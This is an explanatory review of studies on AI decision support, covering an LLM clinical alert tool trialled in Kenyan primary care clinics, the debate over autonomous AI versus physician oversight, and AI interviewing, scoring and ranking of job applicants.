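*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool, AI Consult. An LLM version from early 2024 ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Since January 2025 the tool has run automatically. Whenever a clinician leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of each alert level. The model returns a colour showing the alert level, a reason for it and an action to consider.

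| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | Nothing; opening the advice is optional |
| Red | A possible danger to the patient | Read the advice and acknowledge it before continuing |

Even after a red alert, the clinician may disregard the advice.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because late advice is hard to use.

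The threshold for a red alert was just as hard to set. Missing vital signs, like temperature or pulse, trigger one. Penda at first applied the same rule to gaps in the patient's history, but this produced so many alerts that it had to relax the rule. AI Consult can therefore catch some omissions, which a physician reading AMIE's transcript is likely to miss. But it has only what the clinician typed, so it could point to the baby's heart rate, which Njeri had recorded, but could not detect the whoosh.

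### Fewer errors on paper

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. The gap widened after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

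These results were promising but did not show whether patients were any healthier. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading records is also an imperfect way to test AI Consult, because the tool prompts clinicians to write more down, and a fuller record can look like better care even if the patient got the same treatment.

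In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial at Penda's clinics that measured what happened to patients. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis covers 9,347 of them.

The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which officers had access to the AI. Two family physicians then judged each reported problem.

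Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not show a benefit.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The officers without AI did slightly better in the raw percentages, but those with AI did better after adjustment. This can happen when the two groups work in different places. Suppose there are only two clinics, clinic B has sicker patients, and AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic.

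| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The AI group does worse overall only because most of its patients went to clinic B. Comparing officers within the same clinic removes this distortion.

In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinical officers, not patients, and the groups ended up very uneven across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without AI and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw an officer without AI and 1,088 saw one with it. The researchers adjusted for both the clinic and the individual officer, since a few officers with unusual patients or habits could otherwise have skewed the overall results.

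The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though unlike the raw counts, it depends on a statistical model. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is weaker support than it seems.

### Too few failures

The larger problem is that only 196 patients had a treatment failure. An even split would put 98 failures in each group, and a 23% reduction would mean about 22 fewer in the AI group. Chance alone would produce a gap of 14 or more failures in roughly a third of such trials, and more often than that because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results.

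The researchers had planned for this failure rate but hoped for a much larger effect. They chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. A rough calculation on similar assumptions suggests that detecting a 23% reduction would take more than 40,000 patients. Hospitalization and death were even rarer, with 14 cases in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting a modest change in these events would take over 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial.

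AI Consult's plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so it is unlikely to greatly improve outcomes at these clinics or to make them noticeably worse. A modest benefit is still quite possible. Preventing 5 failures per 1,000 patients, the central estimate, would be a good return on a tool that costs four cents per patient.

Another reason to expect small effects is that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. For example, a patient with a cold will usually recover even if the officer records the wrong virus.

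A panel of family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The result agrees with the earlier study and has the same weakness. The software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the better-rated plans may be partly the AI's own text.

More specific measures of what officers did showed little change. Among feverish patients, 42% got correct antibiotic treatment in the AI group and 46% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was also no clear evidence of a difference in how officers handled malaria, high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involve few patients, so they do not rule out that care improved along with the records. Antibiotic spending did fall by about 15 cents per patient,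 more than the model cost to run.

### One thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, judging the AI's advice, whether the officer followed it, and whether that response was justified.

| Judgment | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
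| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it partly | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
| Officer's response justified | 284 |
| Officer's response not justified | 716 |

The panel rated about 92% of the advice at least mostly safe, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of it, and the panel considered 71.6% of their responses unjustified. Bad advice cannot explain much of this, because only 82 alerts were rated below "mostly safe". At least 150 of the 232 outright refusals therefore concerned advice that the panel considered at least mostly safe. Even if the panel had judged every case of fully following the advice unjustified, officers would still have rejected some or all of the advice in at least 521 of the unjustified responses.

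This looks like automation neglect, which Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, but the officers may have had reasons that were not in the record. The panel had not met the patients, and an officer might have skipped a recommended test because the patient could not pay for it or had already been tested elsewhere. "Partly followed" could also cover an officer who did the one important thing on the AI's list and left out two minor ones. Agweyu and colleagues did not report the officers' reasons, so it is unclear how many of the 716 responses were mistakes.

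Alert fatigue is another likely cause. In the earlier study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid triggering them. At 35%, with a median visit of 11 minutes, an officer would still see about two red alerts an hour. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations are helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Someone who gets a lot of advice that is safe and appropriate but not worth an interruption may start to click through it. The trial also offered no incentive to follow the AI, whereas Penda's encouragement seems to have increased the tool's effect in the earlier study.

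Requiring officers to follow red alerts would also make them follow the 42 bad ones. Doctors are already vulnerable to bad advice, as Qazi and colleagues found when they planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a similar result from a 2023 experiment with 457 US clinicians, whose accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. A more modest rule would let officers refuse a red alert only after recording a reason. This would slow them down, but Penda would also learn which alerts are useless.

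### The case for leaving the doctor out

If clinicians reject most good advice at least in part, perhaps they should not have the final say. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made that argument in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. The article's opening, available from Khosla Ventures as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, lists five tasks at which they think LLMs already equal or outperform doctors: taking a history, forming a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills by relying on it.

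*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) argues that doctors who supervise an AI more accurate than they are will usually make its results worse. It cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which pairing humans with AI helped when the human was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay attributes this to deskilling and algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust advice from software even when it is known to be more accurate.

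Emanuel explained the logic in an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*: if the AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it will mostly add errors. The condition is simple to state. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. The doctor improves the result only if

c × e > w × (1 − e).

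At 99.9% accuracy, the AI makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor who corrects all 10 but wrongly overrules 1% of the AI's right answers raises the total to about 100. At 90% accuracy, the AI makes 1,000 errors. A doctor who corrects half of them and wrongly overrules 1% of the right answers cuts the total to 590.

So the argument depends on how accurate the AI is in a real clinic and how selectively doctors overrule it. It also weights every error equally, but a doctor who wrongly overrules 100 minor recommendations and stops one fatal prescription might still be worth having.

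epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all the underlying data come from vignettes and simulations. It adds that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Two of the authors have a financial interest: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. This is a reason to check how they chose their evidence, but the averages from Vaccaro and colleagues do point the same way.

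### What critics dispute

Few of the critics deny that AI can outperform doctors on a written case. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book predicted that doctors with AI would provide the best care, accepts that AI will often do better when it has "a curated set of facts". In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he now also expects AI to learn to extract those facts from a messy case. The remaining disagreement is about what else doctors contribute. Wachter compares them to doormen, whose value is easy to underestimate if one thinks they only open doors.

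Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in the same post, that doctors' errors kill people, while keeping a doorman does not. They also cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients by chat and recommended treatment. Reviewers rated its recommendations above those of the physicians. Real visits are better evidence than vignettes, but these covered a narrow part of medicine. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, apparently discussing the same study, points out that the patients had simple complaints and that in 21% of cases the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. The physicians also may not have read the AI's recommendations, although they had access to them.

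The American Medical Association objects to the essay's idea of medicine. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Two other physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk must remain a clinician's job however accurate AI becomes (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). Both objections may be right about treatment decisions, where the goal is often unclear. They are weaker reasons for having a doctor check an AI's differential diagnosis if the check makes it worse.

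### What the Kenyan trial offers each side

The red alerts are some of the best evidence from real clinics for the argument made by Emanuel and his co-authors. As that argument would imply, clinicians with full authority over the decision left a great deal of good advice unused. This shows that human control can waste much of what an AI offers. It does not show that the clinicians made the AI's own decisions worse, because they decided first and the AI only checked them.

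In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji draws the opposite lesson from the same trial. Ranji argues that the AI improved the process of care without improving the outcome, so better performance on separate tasks does not establish better care. The warning is sound, since most of the essay's evidence concerns such tasks. But Ranji's statement that the AI "did not affect" treatment failure is stronger than the trial supports. The trial did not detect an effect, but it could easily have missed a one-fifth reduction in treatment failure.

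Neither side can use this trial to judge AI alone, because no patient received care from AI alone. The trial also compared clinical officers with and without AI, while the *JAMA* essay is about physicians. An AI without an officer would have needed someone else to take the vital signs and listen to the baby's heart. On the other hand, GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might give fewer bad alerts and better reasons for the good ones.

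A direct test would add a third group, in which AI made the decisions and staff only examined patients and carried out the plan. In Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla and a co-author call for experiments that put AI in control, though they allow that doctors who use AI may also provide good care. Emanuel told Southwick that uncertainty about regulation, liability and payment is holding back such studies. In clinics like Penda's, a trial would also need tens of thousands of patients to show whether AI alone led to modestly fewer treatment failures than an officer using AI.

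## AI interviews applicants and recruiters decide

Firms that recruit for call centres handle tens of thousands of applicants in a few months and soon learn whether new employees stay. This has allowed a much larger test of the design Google tried with AMIE, in which an AI asks the questions and a person decides.

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs are entry-level and pay about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. Recruiters were to interview the first group (13,557 applications), and an AI voice agent was to interview the second (40,103). Applicants in the third group (13,396) could choose either interviewer.

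The recruiters and the AI followed the same interview guide, which had up to 14 topics, such as commuting, work history and career goals, and allowed follow-up questions. The AI was an LLM connected to speech recognition and a synthetic voice. It began each call by telling applicants that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether the applicant was good enough for an offer.

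*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), citing the 2026 version of the study, reports that the AI group had 12% more offers than the human group and 18% more job starts and one-month stays. The August 2025 version, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), gives the rates behind these comparisons. When the researchers asked PSG's recruiters to predict the results, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality and 48% expected lower retention.

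| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI achieved this even though 7% of its interviews had technical problems and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

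### What offers and one-month retention measure

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI group had about 10 more offers, 10 more job starts and 8 more people still employed after a month. The job starts and retention suggest that recruiters were not simply more lenient towards applicants they had not spoken to, because we would then expect many of the additional hires to drop out before completing a month. The offer rate alone could not show this, since an offer is the recruiter's own judgment.

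In both groups, however, about 82% of the people who started work stayed for a month (626 of 763 after human interviews and 2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews). The gain in retention therefore came from more people starting work.

Staying in the job for a month is also a crude proxy for being a good hire. Retention matters to call centres because, by some US estimates, up to 60% of their workers leave each year. But many who leave by choice go to another job, so an employer can raise retention by hiring people with few alternatives. The 2026 version of the paper adds a more direct measure, the productivity of the workers hired, and reports no decline. This suggests that the additional hires were not worse at the job, but it does not show that AI interviews found better workers.

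The table also includes applicants who never completed an interview. The preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), notes that only about 20% of PSG's applicants completed one in a typical month. If the AI raised that share to 22.4% by being available day and night, offers would rise by 12% without its interviews being any better than a recruiter's. The content of the interviews suggests that a higher completion rate is not the whole explanation.

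### Why recruiters had more to go on

Jabarian and Henkel analysed transcripts from 34,109 applications. The AI's interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the recruiters'. This gap overstates the difference in quality, because recruiters often stopped when they learned that an applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough. About a quarter of the recruiters' interviews ended this way, and 7% of the AI's. A stricter measure counted an interview as "comprehensive" if it covered at least eight topics, the applicant was engaged, and it began and ended naturally. 42% of the AI's interviews and 39% of the recruiters' met this standard.

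The researchers also looked at how applicants spoke. After human interviews, applicants were more likely to get an offer if the conversation had many exchanges and they used a rich vocabulary and complex sentences. They were less likely to get one if they asked many questions or often gave brief signals of agreement. Applicants who talked to the AI showed more of the behaviour associated with offers and less of that associated with rejection.

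The 2026 version attributes the result to "controlled variance". PSG had 131 recruiters assessing applicants, and each recruiter interviews a little differently. The AI was more consistent but still adapted its questions to the answers. A difference between two of its transcripts is therefore more likely to reflect a difference between the applicants. Jabarian calls this "improved signal extraction" in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

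That seems plausible, but the analysis of speech again uses recruiters' offers to define useful information. A rich vocabulary may impress recruiters more than it helps customers. An applicant who asks fewer questions may also learn less about the job.

Another explanation is possible because the experiment changed two things at once. A recruiter who interviewed an applicant also judged that applicant, while a recruiter who had not taken part judged the AI's interviews. On a scale of 1 to 3, recruiters gave the AI's interviews an average score of 2.01 and their own 1.90. They gave the AI's interviews fewer 1s and more 2s, but no more 3s. Perhaps people judge a transcript of someone else's interview more generously than a conversation they found tedious. Adding a group in which recruiters judged their colleagues' interviews would help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having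 one party interview and another judge.

Splitting the job also slowed decisions. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The AI reached applicants a few hours sooner, but the median time from application to first day was 22 days with AI and 19 without. The savings are also uncertain. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier.

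### What an applicant's choice of interviewer signals

Among applicants who had a choice and made one, 78% chose the AI. Many probably did so for convenience, since they could do the interview straight away. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because the AI phoned remote applicants who had not yet chosen and asked them to decide. Among remote applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who came to a recruitment centre.

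Applicants seemed about equally satisfied with AI and recruiter interviews. They found the AI less natural, but 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. Only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, so these figures are rough.

Applicants who chose the AI did somewhat worse on the tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English against 3.37 for those who chose a recruiter. An employer can therefore learn something about applicants from their choice, before the interview begins. Suppose 30% of strong applicants and 15% of weak ones ask for a human. Learning that an applicant asked for a human would then double the odds that the applicant is strong.

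Jabarian and Reshidi used the experiment's data to model what happens when employers act on this information. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the results. If employers offer a choice of interviewer but ignore what it signals, they hire more people, including more poor matches, so applicants gain and employers lose. If employers secretly consider the choice, they hire more accurately, and strong applicants gain at the expense of weak ones. If applicants know that employers consider their choice, employers and strong applicants still gain slightly, but weak applicants are worse off than if employers had assigned interviewers at random.

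These results are calculated from a model. PSG did not run the three policies, and its recruiters could not see whether a remote applicant had chosen the interviewer. But the model shows how an option that looks like a courtesy could harm the applicants who use it, particularly if nobody tells them that the employer tracks their choice.

### Better information or more motivated applicants

An AI interview can improve hiring by giving recruiters better information about each applicant. It can also change who stays in the applicant pool, because some people decline to do it. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two experiments on these effects at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the authors work.

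The platform's AI asks questions for 30 to 40 minutes and sets a short coding task for technical jobs. Unlike PSG's agent, it also assesses the applicant. Its report rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior" and gives an overall score. Recruiters can open the video and transcript but usually don't, so they depend on the AI's interpretation of the answers as well as its questions.

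In the first experiment, the researchers advertised four technical jobs, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an AI interview. They then randomly divided the 1,108 people who completed it between two groups of recruiters, so that both groups assessed similar applicants. One group saw each applicant's CV and an automated score of how well it matched the job, while the other also saw the AI's report. Both groups drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager who knew nothing about the experiment interviewed the finalists.

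The manager passed 46% of the finalists recruiters chose with the AI report and 29% of those chosen without it. The estimated difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 34. Self-selection into the interview cannot explain the difference, because everyone in both groups had completed the interview. But different recruiters worked in the two conditions, so differences in their skill may have contributed.

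Recruiters with the report chose people who had less impressive CVs but demonstrated better skills. This may be because CVs are unreliable. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer reviewed 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the AI on 96% of the skill ratings. This agreement is good evidence that the AI judged the transcripts correctly, but a nervous applicant may know more than a transcript shows.

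The second experiment added the AI interview to a real hiring process for a junior software job. Of 34,493 applicants, the researchers assigned 25,536 to a process that began with an invitation to the AI interview and 8,957 to the usual process. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each. The hiring manager passed 19 from the AI process and 12 from the usual one. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43.

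Only 25% of those invited completed the interview, and recruiters in practice ignored the rest. The finalists from the AI process were therefore people who were willing to spend 40 minutes on an application and whose skills the recruiters could see. Recruiters also had a larger pool to choose from, which could account for 4.5 of the 20 points, according to one of the researchers' simulations. The two experiments had similar results, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that better information explains nearly all of the gain, and Aka and colleagues do not try to separate the effects in the second experiment.

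The researchers did find signs that completing the interview reflects motivation. Five months later, 21% of those who completed and failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Neither group had advanced in the hiring process, so the difference suggests that those who finished were looking harder for work, though they may just be more diligent about updating their profiles. An applicant's predicted chance of passing did not help explain who dropped out once the researchers accounted for the CV score and other characteristics. But the prediction was based on recorded characteristics, so this analysis could not detect whether talented applicants with weak CVs were dropping out.

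Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours in interviews for each hour that recruiters saved. The benefit of AI interviews is likely to be smaller for senior jobs, because an experienced candidate's CV already contains more evidence. Using past data from the platform, the researchers measured how well a model ranked candidates who would pass the final interview above those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the AI's ratings raised the score from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others.

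The main outcome is a better measure than PSG's offer rate because the hiring manager had not seen the AI's report and did not know which recruiters had picked whom. But it is still a judgment from an interview, and some people are better at interviews than at the job. The researchers have no data on how well anyone did the job after being hired.

### When AI scores the same answers as recruiters

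*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compares AI's assessments with recruiters' more directly. The researchers, from Monash University and elsewhere, advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to a one-way interview, in which the applicant records answers to five fixed questions without an interviewer.

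Only 40% of applicants invited to a one-way interview completed it, while 68% of those invited to a live video interview attended. In a third group, which only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the one-way interview. Among applicants with CV scores in the top quarter, 40% completed the one-way interview and 89% clicked the link, so an employer cannot assume that an AI interview removes only weak or unmotivated applicants.

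AI does not seem to have been the main deterrent. Telling applicants that AI rather than people would evaluate their answers lowered completion by only 3 points, which could be chance. In a separate survey experiment, people thought one-way interviews were less fair than live ones and expected more competition in them, because an employer can invite so many applicants.

A widely used commercial AI tool then scored 1,019 completed interviews from their transcripts, and professional recruiters scored the same interviews from the recordings. A year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see who had found a new job or role. A one standard deviation increase in the AI's score was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers put both scores into one model, the differences were 6.8 points for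 the AI's score and a statistically insignificant 0.9 points for the recruiters', so the recruiters' score added little predictive information to the AI's.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Getting a new job somewhere is a loose proxy for being good at the job advertised, and the AI's score explained only about 2% of the variation in who got one. The tool also had an advantage over any single recruiter because its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so its score is closer to the average opinion of a large panel. When all four recruiters rated the same 100 applicants, their scores correlated at 0.66, so averaging their scores would probably have improved their predictions too.

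The recruiters' ratings of later answers correlated at more than 0.80 with their rating of the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, and the later ratings barely improved their predictions. Avery and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the first answer. The recruiters' scores also became less predictive as the day went on.

The shortlist would have been very different depending on whether recruiters or the AI scored the interviews. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. Black, Hispanic and other under-represented applicants made up 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. Whether the AI's shortlist was fairer depends on how well the people on each list would have done the job, which the experiment did not measure.

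### Combining the evidence with a formula

PSG's recruiters had an interview score and two test scores for each applicant, and they weighed these scores differently when the AI had done the interview. After human interviews, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-point higher chance of an offer. After AI interviews, this fell to about 7 points, while the effect of the English score rose from about 11.5 points to 13.7, though that rise is only weakly significant. These figures cover applicants who came to a recruitment centre.

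Such a change can affect who gets the job. Suppose Ana is one standard deviation above average in the interview and one below in English, and Ben is the reverse. Under the recruiters' estimated weights, Ben's chance of an offer is about 3 percentage points higher than Ana's if recruiters interviewed them both, and about 13 percentage points higher if the AI did.

The change looks a little like automation neglect. If the AI's interviews provided more relevant information, recruiters should probably have given them more weight. But a recruiter who has not spoken to an applicant may be right to rely more on a standardised test. To tell which weights were better, researchers would have to check how well each score predicts job performance.

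An employer could instead fix the weights in advance. Researchers call this mechanical combination, as opposed to holistic combination, in which a person weighs everything in their head. Doctors use a simple mechanical rule for newborn babies, the Apgar score, which adds up ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for five signs such as heart rate and muscle tone. For PSG, the rule might be

applicant's score = 0.4 × interview + 0.4 × English + 0.2 × analytical skills,

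with an offer for everyone above a threshold. People can still supply the ratings that go into such a formula. A recruiter could read the AI's transcript and score it, and the formula would then treat that score the same way for every applicant.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled studies that compared two ways of combining information about applicants, holistic judgment and a formula. The outcomes included supervisors' ratings, promotion, training results and university grades. Holistic judgment predicted these outcomes consistently and substantially less well than a formula, even when the experts making the judgments knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, using a formula improved prediction by more than 50%, according to the abstract quoted by Decision Science News. For example,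 if recruiters' overall judgments correlated with later performance at 0.30, a formula's predictions would correlate with it at more than 0.45.

People may do worse than a formula because they apply different weights to different applicants without meaning to. An early good answer or a long day can influence a recruiter, as Avery and colleagues found, while a formula's weights stay the same. PSG's offers seem to have depended on much besides the three scores, which explained only about 12% of the variation in who got an offer. Some recruiters also made offers far more often than others. Part of this variation was legitimate, since applicants differed in experience and recruitment centres had different vacancies, but some was probably inconsistency that a formula would remove.

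Later work supports the finding, although more cautiously. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) conclude that mechanical combination "matches or outperforms" holistic combination in selecting employees and students, but that practitioners seldom use the mechanical method. Aka and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers could overrule the result of an algorithm's job test. Those who did hired people who left sooner than the algorithm's choices would have.

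In hard hiring decisions, a formula is limited because it can only use evidence that somebody has turned into a number. It would ignore an applicant's explanation for a bad test result unless a recruiter had scored it. A formula also needs an outcome to predict, and the measure of that outcome may be flawed. Much of the evidence on job performance uses supervisors' ratings, which are unreliable. If PSG fitted a formula to one-month retention, it might favour applicants with nowhere else to go.

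Finding the best weights also requires past hires with known outcomes. PSG has thousands of these, but an employer with very few would have to choose the weights by judgment or make them equal. Equal weights worked fairly well for pooled diagnoses, where all group members answered the same question. They are harder to justify when one number measures English and another measures motivation.

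## AI ranks applicants before a recruiter looks

PSG's recruiters reviewed the AI's interviews before deciding on offers. An employer with 500 applicants for one job may not have time for that, so it can have software rank them and let a recruiter start at the top. If the recruiter reads only the first 20 applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 480.

### How applications become a ranked list

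Ranking software often begins by removing applicants who lack a hard requirement, such as a licence. It then scores the rest against the job. In the simplest arrangement it scores each CV separately:

s_i = f(r_i, q)

Here r_i is applicant i's CV, q is the list of criteria for the job, and f is the scoring model. Sorting the scores gives the ranking. The employer then sets a cutoff, either a minimum score or a fixed number of applicants. With a fixed number, whether someone gets through also depends on who else applied.

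An LLM can instead pass or fail each applicant, or compare applicants directly. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six formats on four LLMs, using 210 CVs with known differences in qualifications. Numerical scores generally reflected those differences better than pass or fail verdicts did. When the models compared two CVs, their choice depended partly on which CV came first.

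Scoring each CV separately avoids that problem, but rewording a CV may still change its score. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measures how often two applicants swap places when only the presentation changes. The new order may be the right one, so a swap is not necessarily an error. But if a recruiter sees only the top 20 applicants and the 20th and 21st swap places, which of them the recruiter sees depends on the wording of a CV.

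### The first cut limits everything after it

Suppose the software cuts the best of the 500 applicants 40% of the time. The chance of hiring that person is

chance of being among the 20 × chance that the recruiter then picks them.

If the software keeps the best applicant on the list 60% of the time, even a perfect recruiter can hire that person at most 60% of the time. A recruiter who picks the best applicant half the time when that person is on the list will hire them 30% of the time overall. Training that raises the recruiter's success rate from 50% to 60% raises the total to 36%. Halving the rate at which the software cuts the best applicant, from 40% to 20%, raises the total to 40% without any change in the recruiter.

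The same limit applies to any first cut, including a human one. A recruiter who opened 20 of the 500 applications at random would find the best applicant 4% of the time, and one who skimmed all of them in an afternoon might well miss that person more than 40% of the time. So the employer should compare the ranking with the screening method it would otherwise use.

Better information at this stage can move good applicants above the cutoff. In the micro1 experiments, CV scores clustered near the maximum, so they did little to distinguish applicants. Aka and colleagues looked at finalists who scored below the maximum for their job. Of those recruiters chose with the AI's interview report, 62% had at least a mid-level rating in all three technical skills, compared with 32% of those chosen without it. The AI itself gave these ratings, but the results of the hiring manager's blind interviews also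 favored finalists chosen with the report.

An employer will struggle to measure its own 40%, because it learns nothing more about the people it cut. Training the software on past recruiting data may not help. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that such data mix up an applicant's qualifications with whether a recruiter ever saw the applicant. An applicant in 300th place in the old ranking got no phone call, and a new model may learn from this that similar people are unsuitable.

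### One tool in three procedures

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. In its existing process for senior posts, recruiters and the hiring manager separately scored the applicants on a four-point scale, then met to agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted applicants took a personality test and had an interview. After reference checks, the hiring manager made the final choice.

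The AI tool removes applicants who don't meet the mandatory requirements, interviews the rest by text chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers compared three ways of adding it to the hiring process.

| Design | What the AI replaces | Who considers a low-ranked applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Intake only | The application step and the check of hard requirements | Recruiters and the hiring manager, who still score everyone who passes the check |
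| Ranking before the meeting | Also the separate human scores | The shortlist meeting, which starts from the AI's ranking |
| Ranking with a cut-off | Also the shortlist meeting | Nobody |

In the middle design, the meeting's members can still choose any applicant, but they no longer arrive with their own opinions. Accepting the AI's ranking takes no effort, while overruling it means looking through an applicant's detailed scores. The researchers therefore expect automation bias, though they did not measure it.

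If the ranking has a cut-off, interviewers can still disagree with the AI's order, and the hiring manager can still reject its top-ranked applicant. But neither can reconsider the applicants below the cut-off, because they never see them.

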